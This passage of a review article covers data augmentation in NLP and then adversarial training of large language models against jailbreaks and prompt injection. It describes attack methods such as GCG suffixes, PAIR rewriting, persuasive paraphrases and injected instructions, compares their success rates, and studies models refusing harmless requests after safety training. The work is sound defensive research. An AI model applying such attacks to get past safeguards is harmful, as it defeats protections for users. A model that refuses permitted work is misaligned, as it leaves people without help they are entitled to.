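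Their back-translation results suggest the same thing. The translated reviews were almost identical to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.9999 out of 1. Training a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on these copies alone gave 83.1% accuracy, about the same as the 83.0% from the originals. Training on both gave 98.3%. The near-duplicates probably added too little new information to explain this gain, but they would raise accuracy if versions of the same reviews were in both the training and test sets.

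### FreeLB and NEFTune

FreeLB's gains also shrink as the starting model gets stronger. On GLUE, a benchmark that combines several language-understanding tasks, Zhu and colleagues used it to raise BERT's test score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. This may be partly because RoBERTa had less room to improve.

For blending, the effect of pretraining is less clear. In the DoubleMix experiments with 1,000 to 10,000 sentence pairs, three mixup variants raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 0.7 to 0.9 points and RoBERTa's by 0.8 to 1.1. These gains may not show that blending adds something pretraining does not, because back-translation also raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.6 points in the same experiments, whereas Longpre and colleagues found mostly losses for RoBERTa on MNLI.

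NEFTune produced a much larger change, but on a different kind of measure. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written answers. They evaluated it with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges how often the fine-tuned model's answers are better than a reference model's. With GPT-4 as the judge, NEFTune raised the win rate from 29.8% to 64.7%. With ChatGPT as the judge, the win rate rose from 48.3% to 62.6%, less than half the gain measured with GPT-4.

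The NEFTune model also wrote much longer answers, and automated judges tend to score longer answers higher. To test whether length explained the higher score, Jain and colleagues asked the ordinary model for long answers. Its score rose, but by much less than it did with NEFTune. NEFTune made little difference on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it seems to change a model's way of answering more than its knowledge.

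Hugging Face, which added NEFTune to its TRL training library, partly replicated the result. Its documentation reports a gain of about 25% on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, after training the Mistral 7B model on answers written by volunteers, and typically smaller gains when the training data is synthetic. NEFTune doesn't help on every task, and it slightly lowered clean accuracy in Cohen and colleagues' word-relation test.

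### How strong the change should be

Wei and Zou tested EDA with 5% to 50% of the words in each sentence changed. A rate of 10% worked well for all four operations. Deletion helped most at low rates but severely reduced accuracy at high ones, because a sentence that has lost half its words is often unintelligible. Replacing too many words with synonyms also hurt, and swapping words stopped helping at about 30%. Random insertion was the least sensitive to the rate, probably because it keeps all the original words in order.

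In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar optimum during pretraining. High-quality text may run out before computing power does, so developers may have to reuse the same text many times. The researchers trained a model of 150 million parameters repeatedly on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the amount usually recommended for that size. The model received altered tokens as input but always had to predict the original ones. The table shows its lowest loss on unaltered text it had not seen in training.

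| Change to the input tokens | Lowest loss | Passes through the data at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% hidden | 3.910 | 28 |
| 30% hidden | 3.923 | 40 |
| 5% replaced at random | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| 30% replaced at random | 3.865 | 44 |

Replacing 15% of the tokens lowered perplexity from about 55 to 47. It also raised average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests from 41.0% to 42.5%, although such a small model scores close to chance on some of them. Replacing tokens worked better than hiding them, perhaps because the model had to detect which tokens were wrong.

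The best replacement rate depended on what else made training harder. When the model also had to read some texts backwards and predict tokens further ahead, replacing 5% gave a loss of 3.805, while replacing 15% gave 3.879. An engineer who adds several kinds of noise should therefore use less of each than would work best alone.

Learning sentence embeddings requires even weaker changes. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) trained BERT to give two versions of the same sentence similar vectors and different sentences dissimilar ones. In the simplest setup, they ran the unaltered sentence through the network twice. Dropout switched off different random parts of the network each time, so the two vectors differed slightly. In the other setups, they also edited the text. The table shows the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between the similarity of the vectors and human ratings of sentence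 pairs.

| Difference between the two versions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Dropout only | 82.5 |
| Dropout, with 10% of the sentence cropped | 77.8 |
| Dropout, with synonyms substituted | 77.4 |
| Dropout, with one word deleted | 75.9 |
| Dropout, with 30% of the words deleted | 68.2 |
| Dropout, with 30% of the sentence cropped | 63.6 |

Deleting a single word lowered the score by almost seven points. Models score higher on this test when they detect small differences in meaning, and training a model to treat "the dog bit the man" and "the dog bit the" as equivalent makes it less able to detect them. A topic classifier can ignore such differences, so this result is weak evidence about classification.

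### Comparing the approaches with few labels

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2021) made the broadest direct comparison in *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP*. They fine-tuned BERT on 11 datasets with 10 or 100 labelled examples per class. Besides adversarial embedding shifts and mixup, they tested cutoff, which blanks out part of a text's embeddings. The table shows average accuracy over ten of the datasets, excluding one that is scored with a different measure.

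| Training | Where the change occurs | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 58.7% | 70.1% |
| Synonym replacement | Text | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| Random insertion | Text | 59.0% | 70.6% |
| Random deletion | Text | 58.9% | 70.1% |
| Replacement of less informative words | Text | 59.1% | 69.4% |
| Back-translation | Text | 58.4% | 70.2% |
| Cutoff | Vectors | 59.0% | 70.1% |
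| Mixup | Vectors | 57.5% | 67.6% |
| Adversarial shifts | Vectors | 53.9% | 65.8% |

No method raised average accuracy by even half a point at both sizes. These small differences mean little, since each score is an average over only three random samples of training data and the 95% confidence intervals often exceed ten points. With ten examples per class, BERT scored close to chance on the three tasks that involve judging whether one text follows from or answers another, so these tasks could hardly show any benefit.

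In the survey, adversarial shifts lowered accuracy on film-review sentences from 82.7% to 69.8% with 100 examples per class. Miyato and colleagues had used such shifts to reduce the error rate on full film reviews from 7.4% to 6.2%, while random shifts reduced it only to 7.2%. The survey used the same training settings for every method and dataset, so a poorly chosen radius may explain much of the difference between the two results.

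Adversarial shifts did better when the survey added 5,000 unlabelled texts per class and trained BERT to give the same prediction before and after a text was changed. With ten labels per class on AG News, accuracy rose from 78.8% with ordinary training to 82.3% with adversarial shifts and 82.1% with back-translation. Ordinary training did not use the unlabelled texts, so part of these gains comes from the extra data. Across all the tasks, back-translation gave the most consistent gains in this setting.

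For translation, blending seems to help at least as much as editing words, and combining the two helps more. *AdMix* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) makes three edited versions of each sentence by replacing, swapping and dropping words. It blends the embeddings of the three versions, then blends the result with the original, for both the source sentence and its translation. The table gives BLEU scores, with the number of training sentence pairs in the first row.

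| Training | Chinese to English | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 1.25 million | 4.5 million | 160,000 |
| Ordinary | 45.4 | 27.3 | 34.4 |
| Swapping words | 45.9 | 27.5 | 34.7 |
| Dropping words | 45.8 | 27.6 | 35.0 |
| Replacing words | 46.4 | 27.6 | 35.0 |
| Blending two sentence pairs | 46.1 | 28.1 | 35.5 |
| AdMix | 47.1 | 28.3 | 37.1 |

AdMix gained most on the smallest dataset. Part of its advantage may come from an extra loss term, which the simpler methods lacked, that penalises different predictions for the original and the blend. Within AdMix, changing 10% of the words worked better than changing 20% to 40%.

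### Labels that no longer fit

Augmentation can lower accuracy by training the model on wrong labels. The simplest discrete example is a copy that loses the word "not" but keeps the old label. Under EDA's recommended settings for a training set of 500 sentences, the program chooses deletion for a quarter of the copies and then removes each word with a probability of 5%, so a given "not" disappears from 1.25% of the copies. With 16 copies per sentence, there is an 18% chance that at least one loses it. The other copies outnumber the bad one, which may be why EDA tolerates such errors at low rates. If the program used only deletion at a rate of 50%, half of the copies would lose the "not".

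Whether an edit damages an example depends on the task. The survey's average excludes CoLA, a dataset in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. EDA's edits are meant to preserve meaning, not grammar, so they can make a sentence ungrammatical while its label remains "grammatical". With ten examples per class, BERT's score on CoLA fell from 12.9 to between 5 and 9 with every text method, on a correlation scale where 100 is perfect. The score was 12.4 with cutoff and 4.0 with mixup.

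The survey team also checked by hand whether labels still fitted the altered text, using 25 examples for each method they examined. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, language-model replacements made 24% of the labels wrong and cutoff made 4% wrong. But with 100 training examples per class, the language-model replacements gave higher accuracy (61.5%, against 59.3% for cutoff). On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of long posts sorted by topic, they made no label wrong in the sample but lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 60.0% with ten training examples per class. Wrong labels therefore explain only part of the effect on accuracy, though with such small samples, chance could have strongly affected these results.

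In the continuous case, a blend of two classes may resemble a third. Researchers call this manifold intrusion. *inversedMixup* exposes it by turning the blended vector back into text:

1. BERT turns each of two texts into a single vector, and the program blends the two vectors.
2. A small trained layer, the adaptor, converts the blend into an input that a larger language model, Llama 3, can use.
3. Llama 3 writes the sentence that the vector appears to represent. The researchers had trained the adaptor so that Llama 3 could reconstruct ordinary sentences from their BERT vectors.

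Kong and colleagues blended "What is the Milky Way?", which asks for a description, with "What year was Mercury discovered?", which asks for a number. An equal blend produced "What is the name of this planet?" This question asks for the name of a thing, a third category, but mixup would label it half description and half number. Blends with 90% of the weight on one question also sometimes fell into a third category. When GPT-4o checked 100 generated questions, mismatches between question and label were rarer the more heavily the blend favored one text.

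This shows that mixed labels can be wrong for the generated sentences, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary mixup, because the larger model may have added the new topic when generating the sentence, and a classifier trained with ordinary mixup never receives that sentence.

Kong and colleagues also used the method to make training data, replacing each mixed label with one chosen by the language model. The new labels gave better accuracy than the mixed ones at every blending weight tested. Averaged over the three datasets, the complete method reached 58.1% accuracy with one example per class, compared with 55.2% for mixup. On the full datasets, it reached 85.5%, compared with 84.2% for mixup. Some of this gain may come from the language model's knowledge of the categories.

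Blending is especially risky for tasks that depend on small differences in wording. In the survey, mixup reduced BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 45.0% to 35.7% with 100 examples per class. According to the DoubleMix paper, such losses occur because one word can change whether a sentence follows from another. Blending can still help on this kind of task: in the paper's own tests, TMix improved BERT on MNLI with 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, but not with the full training set.

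### Ignoring changes that matter

Even with correct labels, augmentation can make a model too insensitive to changes in meaning. It teaches the model to keep its answer when the text changes, and most methods include few examples in which the answer should change. A model that learns to treat "the hotel is cheap" and "the hotel is inexpensive" alike might also give the same answer for "the hotel is expensive".

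Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, distinguish two kinds of error. If *y* is the true label and *f* the model's prediction, a model is fickle when

$$y(\tilde{x}) = y(x) \quad\text{but}\quad f(\tilde{x}) \ne f(x),$$

and obstinate when

$$y(\tilde{x}) \ne y(x) \quad\text{but}\quad f(\tilde{x}) = f(x).$$

Ordinary robustness tests measure only fickle errors, in which a model changes its prediction after an edit that preserves the text's meaning. In experiments on sentence-pair inference and paraphrase recognition, Chen, Ji and Evans found that training against fickle errors could make models more obstinate, meaning that they more often keep the same prediction after an edit that changes the correct answer. Accuracy on unaltered text may not reveal this, because an ordinary test set contains few pairs of texts that differ by a single word that changes the correct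 answer.

Their remedy uses both kinds of edit, pulling the model's internal vector for a text towards that of a version with the same meaning and pushing it away from that of a version with a different meaning. This reduced both kinds of error, but it requires edits that reliably change the label, such as negations or antonyms, which are harder to generate automatically than typos.

### Text from new sources

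A model can score well on ordinary test data by using a shortcut, a pattern that happens to predict the label in one dataset. In MNLI, sentence pairs that share many words usually have the label "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. A model that relies on shared words will wrongly give that label to the pair "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use blending to weaken such shortcuts. They first train a small model, which tends to learn the easy patterns, and treat the examples it gets wrong as exceptions to those patterns. When they train the main model, they blend each typical example's vector with the vector of an exception from the same class, giving the exception up to half of the weight. The method doesn't need mixed labels because both examples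 have the same label.

The next table shows BERT's average accuracy on three sentence-pair tasks. GroupDRO, which does no blending, trains the model to do well on the group of examples where it currently does worst.

| Training | Usual test data | Data that break the shortcut | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | 50.7% | 63.1% |
| GroupDRO | 87.1% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
| InterpoLated Learning | 87.4% | 67.1% | 68.9% |

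Gaining 16 points for a loss of 0.4 is worthwhile for anyone who expects unfamiliar text. But GroupDRO achieved about three quarters of that gain, so giving more weight to exceptions, rather than blending itself, probably accounts for much of the benefit. The loss was larger on a dataset of abusive tweets, where average accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.8% while accuracy on the groups that contradict the shortcut rose from 35.6% to 61.2%.

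Korakakis and colleagues also tested the method on GLUE-X, which covers familiar tasks but draws its test examples from other sources. Average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.4%. Longpre and colleagues expected generic edits and paraphrases to help with text from new sources only when the pretraining data contained little similar text.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 100 answers with 95% confidence each and gets 85 right, it is overconfident by ten percentage points. Expected calibration error averages such gaps over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Mixup might reduce this error because mixed labels discourage probabilities close to 100%, but labels that describe the blended examples inaccurately could distort the model's confidence.

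Evidence on text is limited. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup Guided by Area Under the Margin and Saliency* (Park and Caragea, 2022) tested pretrained models on inference, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning. Its version of mixup chooses which examples to blend based on how easily the model learns them and which parts of the text influence it most. This version had lower calibration error than the other methods compared, on both the usual test data and data from new sources, and its accuracy was similar to theirs. Park and Caragea also combined it with standard corrections for overconfidence, so plain mixup might not do as well.

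## Which approach makes large language models harder to attack?

Training on both attack text (discrete) and embedding shifts (continuous) protects language models against jailbreaks better than training on either alone, at least in tests on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give a harmful answer it should refuse. Embedding shifts take far less computation to produce than attack text, but training on them alone leaves models vulnerable to reworded requests. Embedding shifts also brought no benefit in the one direct test against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for somebody else.

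### A loss with three parts

A classifier picks one of a few labels, so training only has to make the right label more probable. A language model can phrase a harmful answer in countless ways, and it can also look perfectly safe by refusing everything. The usual loss for adversarial training therefore has three parts. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with R2D2, a discrete training method, and Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use this version:

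$$\min_\theta\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid \tilde x)}_{\text{away from harm}}\;\underbrace{-\;\mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(y\mid \tilde x)}_{\text{towards safety}}\;\underbrace{-\;\mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is an altered version of a harmful request $x$, $\hat y$ is a harmful reply, and $y$ is a safe one. The pair $(x_u, y_u)$ is an ordinary request with a good answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that without the third term, the model could end up giving a generic refusal to every prompt.

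The attacker's goal changes too. Against a classifier, the search looks for any change that raises the loss on the right label. Here it looks for the version of the request that makes one particular harmful reply most likely:

$$\tilde x = \arg\max_{x'\in S(x)} \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x').$$

If an altered request gets the harmful reply with a probability of 20% and the safe one with 50%, the first two terms of the loss are −1.61 and 0.69, which sum to −0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 1% and 90%, the sum falls to −4.50. Most of that drop comes from the first term, which has no lower limit. Making a harmful reply ten times rarer always lowers the loss by 2.3, even if the model already almost never gives it. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore add cut-offs to the first two terms to stop training from lowering either too far. They also tried the original form of the first term,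 −log(1 − *p*), which cannot fall below zero, but no model they trained with it was both robust and useful.

### Searching for attack text or shifting embeddings

R2D2 searches for $\tilde x$ with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that appends a string of tokens to the request. GCG uses gradients to propose token swaps, tests them on the model and keeps those that make the harmful reply more likely. R2D2 saves some computation by refreshing its strings only every few training steps. Training a model with 7 billion parameters still took 128 GPU-hours (eight GPUs for 16 hours).

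Continuous adversarial training (CAT), developed by Xhonneux and colleagues, shifts the request's embeddings instead, using ten steps of projected gradient descent. Each token's embedding may move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Producing one adversarial example takes ten forward and ten backward passes, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that CAT uses at least 299 times less computation over the whole training. The saving in running time was smaller but still large. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) needed about 13 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model with CAT.

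CAT made all five models in the original study more robust to text-based attacks. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the replies, succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT and 40% of the time against the version trained with R2D2. It still succeeded often against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B trained with CAT. A variant called CAPO drops the usefulness term and instead rewards the model for preferring the safe reply by a fixed margin more than its original version did. No attack in the main tests succeeded against Phi-3-mini after CAPO training.

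The embedding shifts seem to provide the protection, since fine-tuning with the same loss but without them brought no gain. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would give, so the correlation is weak evidence about models in general.

### Refusing harmless requests

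A model can resist attacks by refusing anything that resembles its harmful training requests. Those requests are mostly commands, so Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands in the same style to test for this. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered some politely worded harmful requests. In the *MixAT* tests, R2D2 answered 30% of the 40 harmless commands, while the published CAT model answered 97.5%.

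Standard knowledge tests miss this problem because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a user's message. R2D2 refused mainly when the template was present. Researchers had tested its safety with the template and its knowledge without it, so the model looked safe and useful.

CAT also makes models refuse harmless requests, but this shows up in a harder test, XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests designed to expose overcautious models. Zephyr-7B answered 98.8% of these requests before CAT and about half afterward.

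### Embedding shifts around paraphrases

Dékány and colleagues compared discrete and continuous training on the same models and then combined them in two ways. Their discrete method trains on paraphrases that a language model writes using 40 persuasion strategies. One combination, DualAT, alternates between batches of unshifted paraphrases and batches of original requests with shifted embeddings. The other, MixAT, shifts the embeddings of the paraphrases themselves, so the search covers

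$$S_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\},$$

where *R(x)* contains the embeddings of the paraphrases. By default, half the batches use paraphrases and the other half use shifted versions of the original requests.

The table shows results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. The first column of figures gives the share of these requests that succeeded, either in plain form or with at least one of six attacks. The last column gives the share of XSTest requests that the model answered.

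| Training | At least one success | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 77.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 94.0% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| DualAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 74.0% |
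| MixAT with GCG strings | 7.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 56.4% |

Training on paraphrases alone hardly protected against GCG's strings, and CAT alone left the model vulnerable to rewriting. An attacker who can try every attack needs only one to work, so combining the methods lowered the figures in the first column much more than either method did alone. AMDA, which combined mixup with adversarial examples, brought a similar gain for classifiers.

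DualAT and MixAT differ by only three of the 40 requests, but a further test by Dékány and colleagues provides better evidence. They varied the share of paraphrase batches from 10% to 90%. Averaged over the nine settings, at least one attack succeeded on 14% of requests with MixAT and 38% with DualAT. When all the batches used paraphrases, shifting their embeddings cut this rate from 77.5% to 12.5%, while the share of harmless requests answered barely changed (94.0% without shifts and 93.6% with them). Those two models differed only in the shifts, so the shifts add protection that paraphrases do not provide.

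MixAT's advantage in answering harmless requests is less certain. Three MixAT models that differed only in their random training seed answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Averaged over the nine settings, MixAT answered 59% and DualAT 53%, a much smaller gap than in the table (74.0% and 47.2%).

On larger models, MixAT kept its lead in robustness but refused more harmless requests. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded, followed by the share of XSTest prompts the model answered.

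| Training | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% / 98.0% | 100.0% / 99.2% | 100.0% / 98.8% |
| Paraphrases | 70.0% / 84.4% | 85.0% / 71.6% | 100.0% / 92.0% |
| CAT | 82.5% / 48.4% | 92.5% / 52.4% | 82.5% / 42.0% |
| MixAT | 25.0% / 40.0% | 15.0% / 40.4% | 7.5% / 47.2% |

All three MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless requests. Training on paraphrases alone preserved usefulness much better, but it gave the largest model no protection against an attacker who can try every method.

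Latent adversarial training shifts the vectors in a model's hidden layers instead of its embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues published a version of Llama 3 trained this way. For 40.0% of requests, at least one attack succeeded against it, and it answered 63.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest. It was less robust than MixAT but refused fewer harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce this result with the public code. The versions of Zephyr-7B they trained either remained almost undefended or lost much of their ability. The most robust one scored 31.7% on easy science questions, compared with 81.0% before training.

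MixAT has to keep generating attacks against the model as it trains. When Dékány and colleagues instead prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, the attack success rate after training doubled, for instance from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. Training Zephyr-7B cost about $11 with MixAT, $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2. MixAT was cheaper than CAT because it used 300 updates instead of 760, though each update took about one and a half times as long. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training data raised the cost to $80.

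### Requests unlike the training data

A search within a small radius can only find attacks close to the requests in the training set. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. They distinguish two errors, since training may miss the worst shift around a given request or may never include that kind of request.

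Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) addresses the second error with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. Given a harmful reply, this model writes requests that could have led to that reply. DAT generates 1,000 requests for each of 100 harmful behaviours and keeps the 16 that work best against the model being trained. It then shifts the embeddings of these requests as CAT does, but only the number of steps limits the radius.

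The table shows the share of 100 test requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama 3. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a request, and inpainting uses the diffusion model to write requests.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
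| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Generated requests without shifts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

The discrete and continuous parts of DAT again protect against different attacks. With only generated requests or only embedding shifts, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests, but with both the rate was 36%. DAT's lead over MixAT comes entirely from the inpainting attack, and DAT also uses inpainting to make its training requests. MixAT did slightly better against GCG and PAIR. The comparison therefore doesn't show how DAT would perform on a kind of request that neither model had seen in training.

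It also shows how much these figures depend on the choice of attacks. With GCG strings added, MixAT's rate on Llama 3 was 15% in its own study and 77% in this one. The share of harmless requests answered is not comparable between the studies either, because the untrained model scored 98% in one and 66% in the other.

The quality of the generated requests mattered as well as their number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective requests for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. At similar levels of helpfulness, the model trained on the most effective requests resisted 78% of inpainting attacks, and the other resisted 39%. Training on a single effective request per behaviour raised resistance to 46%, above the result for the 16 least effective.

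### Giving hard examples more weight

Another way to improve continuous training is to change how it averages the losses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, argue that a plain average pays too little attention to the few requests on which the model is still easy to attack. Their method, WARDEN, keeps the attacks of CAT, CAPO or MixAT but replaces the average of the losses $\ell_i$ with

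$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i/\tau}\right),$$

plus a term that does not depend on the losses. When τ is large, this is close to the average, and when τ is small, it is close to the highest loss. For five requests with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.4, the average is 0.40. At τ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.74, and the hardest request supplies 75% of the weight in the next update instead of 20%. WARDEN either learns τ along with the model or recalculates it for every batch.

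On Mistral-7B, WARDEN lowered CAT's average success rate over four kinds of attack from 10.0% to 5.6%. On Llama 3, learning τ cut the rate from 6.3% to zero, but the share of harmless commands answered fell from 100% to 65%. Recalculating τ for every batch lowered the rate only to 4.5% but caused no extra refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN, an automated attack that CAT already resists well, but not PAIR or persuasive paraphrases, which are CAT's main weakness. Changing the weights also cannot add kinds of request that the training data lack.

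### The cost in ordinary answers

Fu and Wang followed their theorem about embedding shifts with experiments on six language models. They measured usefulness by each model's win rate on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model, with a correction for answer length. A win rate of 50% means that the two are equally good. Their own version of CAT adds a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values:

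$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2 .$$

The attack columns below average their results over six attacks.

| Model | Attacks: original | CAT | With penalty | Win rate: original | CAT | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
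| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT reduced attack success on every model, but it also lowered every win rate, by 14 to 75 points. Mistral-7B went from usually beating the reference to usually losing to it. Multiple-choice tests show much smaller drops. In the *MixAT* experiments on Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, CAT lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 77.7% to 76.5% and the conversation score from 85.3 to 71.8.

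The penalty recovered much of the loss on Vicuna and some of it on Mistral, but it deepened the loss on Llama 3.1 and slightly lowered the win rate on the other three models. Even the gains are hard to attribute to the penalty, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial terms from 0.5 to 0.1 in those runs. A lower weight alone should preserve usefulness and weaken protection, as happened on Vicuna and Mistral. On Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, though, attack success fell by several points while the win rate changed little, so the penalty may help some models.

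Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. MixAT uses LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to the model. Dékány and colleagues found that multiplying these weights by a factor between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 made the model refuse too often.

### Prompt injection

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on continuous embedding perturbations did worse than training on fixed attack text in its tests of prompt injection. The user in these tests is honest, so the model should carry on with the user's task as if the injected instruction were absent. Refusing the task also counts as a failure.

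Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to prefer replies that answer the user over replies that follow an injected instruction. The baseline used injections written from fixed templates. The continuous versions also inserted ten vectors into each injection, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". Five or ten gradient steps then adjusted these vectors to make the model follow the injection. In the table, an attack counts as successful if at least one of six fixed test injections worked.

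| Training | Steps | Attack success | Broad knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Vectors at random positions | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
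| | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

More steps improved security but reduced usefulness, and none of the six versions matched fixed text on security. But the test favours fixed text because its injections resemble those in the training data. When Chen and colleagues let an attacker adapt to the model trained on fixed text, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% to between 84.6% and 95.1%, depending on the attack. They did not run adaptive attacks on the continuous versions, so the table does not show which kind of training resists them better.

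Searching for attack text during training helped against adaptive attacks. For each training example, an attacking language model proposed eight injections in each of 30 rounds, a second model scored the results, and training used the best of the 240. This lowered the success rate of one adaptive attack, which is allowed up to 800 attempts per task, from 89.1% to 29.2%. It also took a lot of compute, 288 GPU-hours on newer GPUs than R2D2 had used.

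A change to the loss then lowered the rate to 12.3%. The standard loss for such preferences, direct preference optimization (DPO), measures progress relative to the original model's behaviour on the same attacked input. Chen and colleagues object that this ties the new model to an insecure one. Their SecPO loss compares it with the original model's behaviour on the clean input *x*:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid\tilde x)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}\right).$$

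Here $p_0$ is the original model, *y* answers the user and $\hat y$ follows the injection. DPO uses the attacked input $\tilde x$ in both denominators, while SecPO uses the clean input. Suppose the new model gives each reply a probability of 30% under attack. The original model gave *y* 5% and $\hat y$ 90% under attack, but gave *y* 60% and $\hat y$ 0.1% on the clean input. Before multiplication by β, the difference in brackets is 2.9 under DPO, so the example looks largely solved. Under SecPO it is −6.4, so training continues to raise the probability of *y* relative to $\hat y$.

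This training did not noticeably reduce usefulness. Chen and colleagues also reused the stored injections to train Qwen3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model. On AgentDojo, a test of models that use tools, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded against the trained model on 8.8% of tasks. The rate was 78.8% after training on fixed text and 11.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has its own undisclosed defences.

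The poor results of continuous training here do not contradict those of CAT and MixAT, because the experiments differ in three ways. First, to resist jailbreaks, a model needs to learn only one response, refusal, and it can pass the robustness tests even if embedding shifts make it too cautious. Under prompt injection, the model must keep doing useful work while ignoring part of its input. Second, the continuous versions in *SecPO* used the DPO loss, which Chen and colleagues found to limit security, and they did not try embedding shifts with their improved loss. Third, CAT and MixAT move the embeddings of existing words by a limited distance, whereas the *SecPO* experiment inserted extra vectors with no fixed radius. A fairer test for prompt injection would shift the embeddings of strong injections found by text search, as MixAT does with paraphrases.
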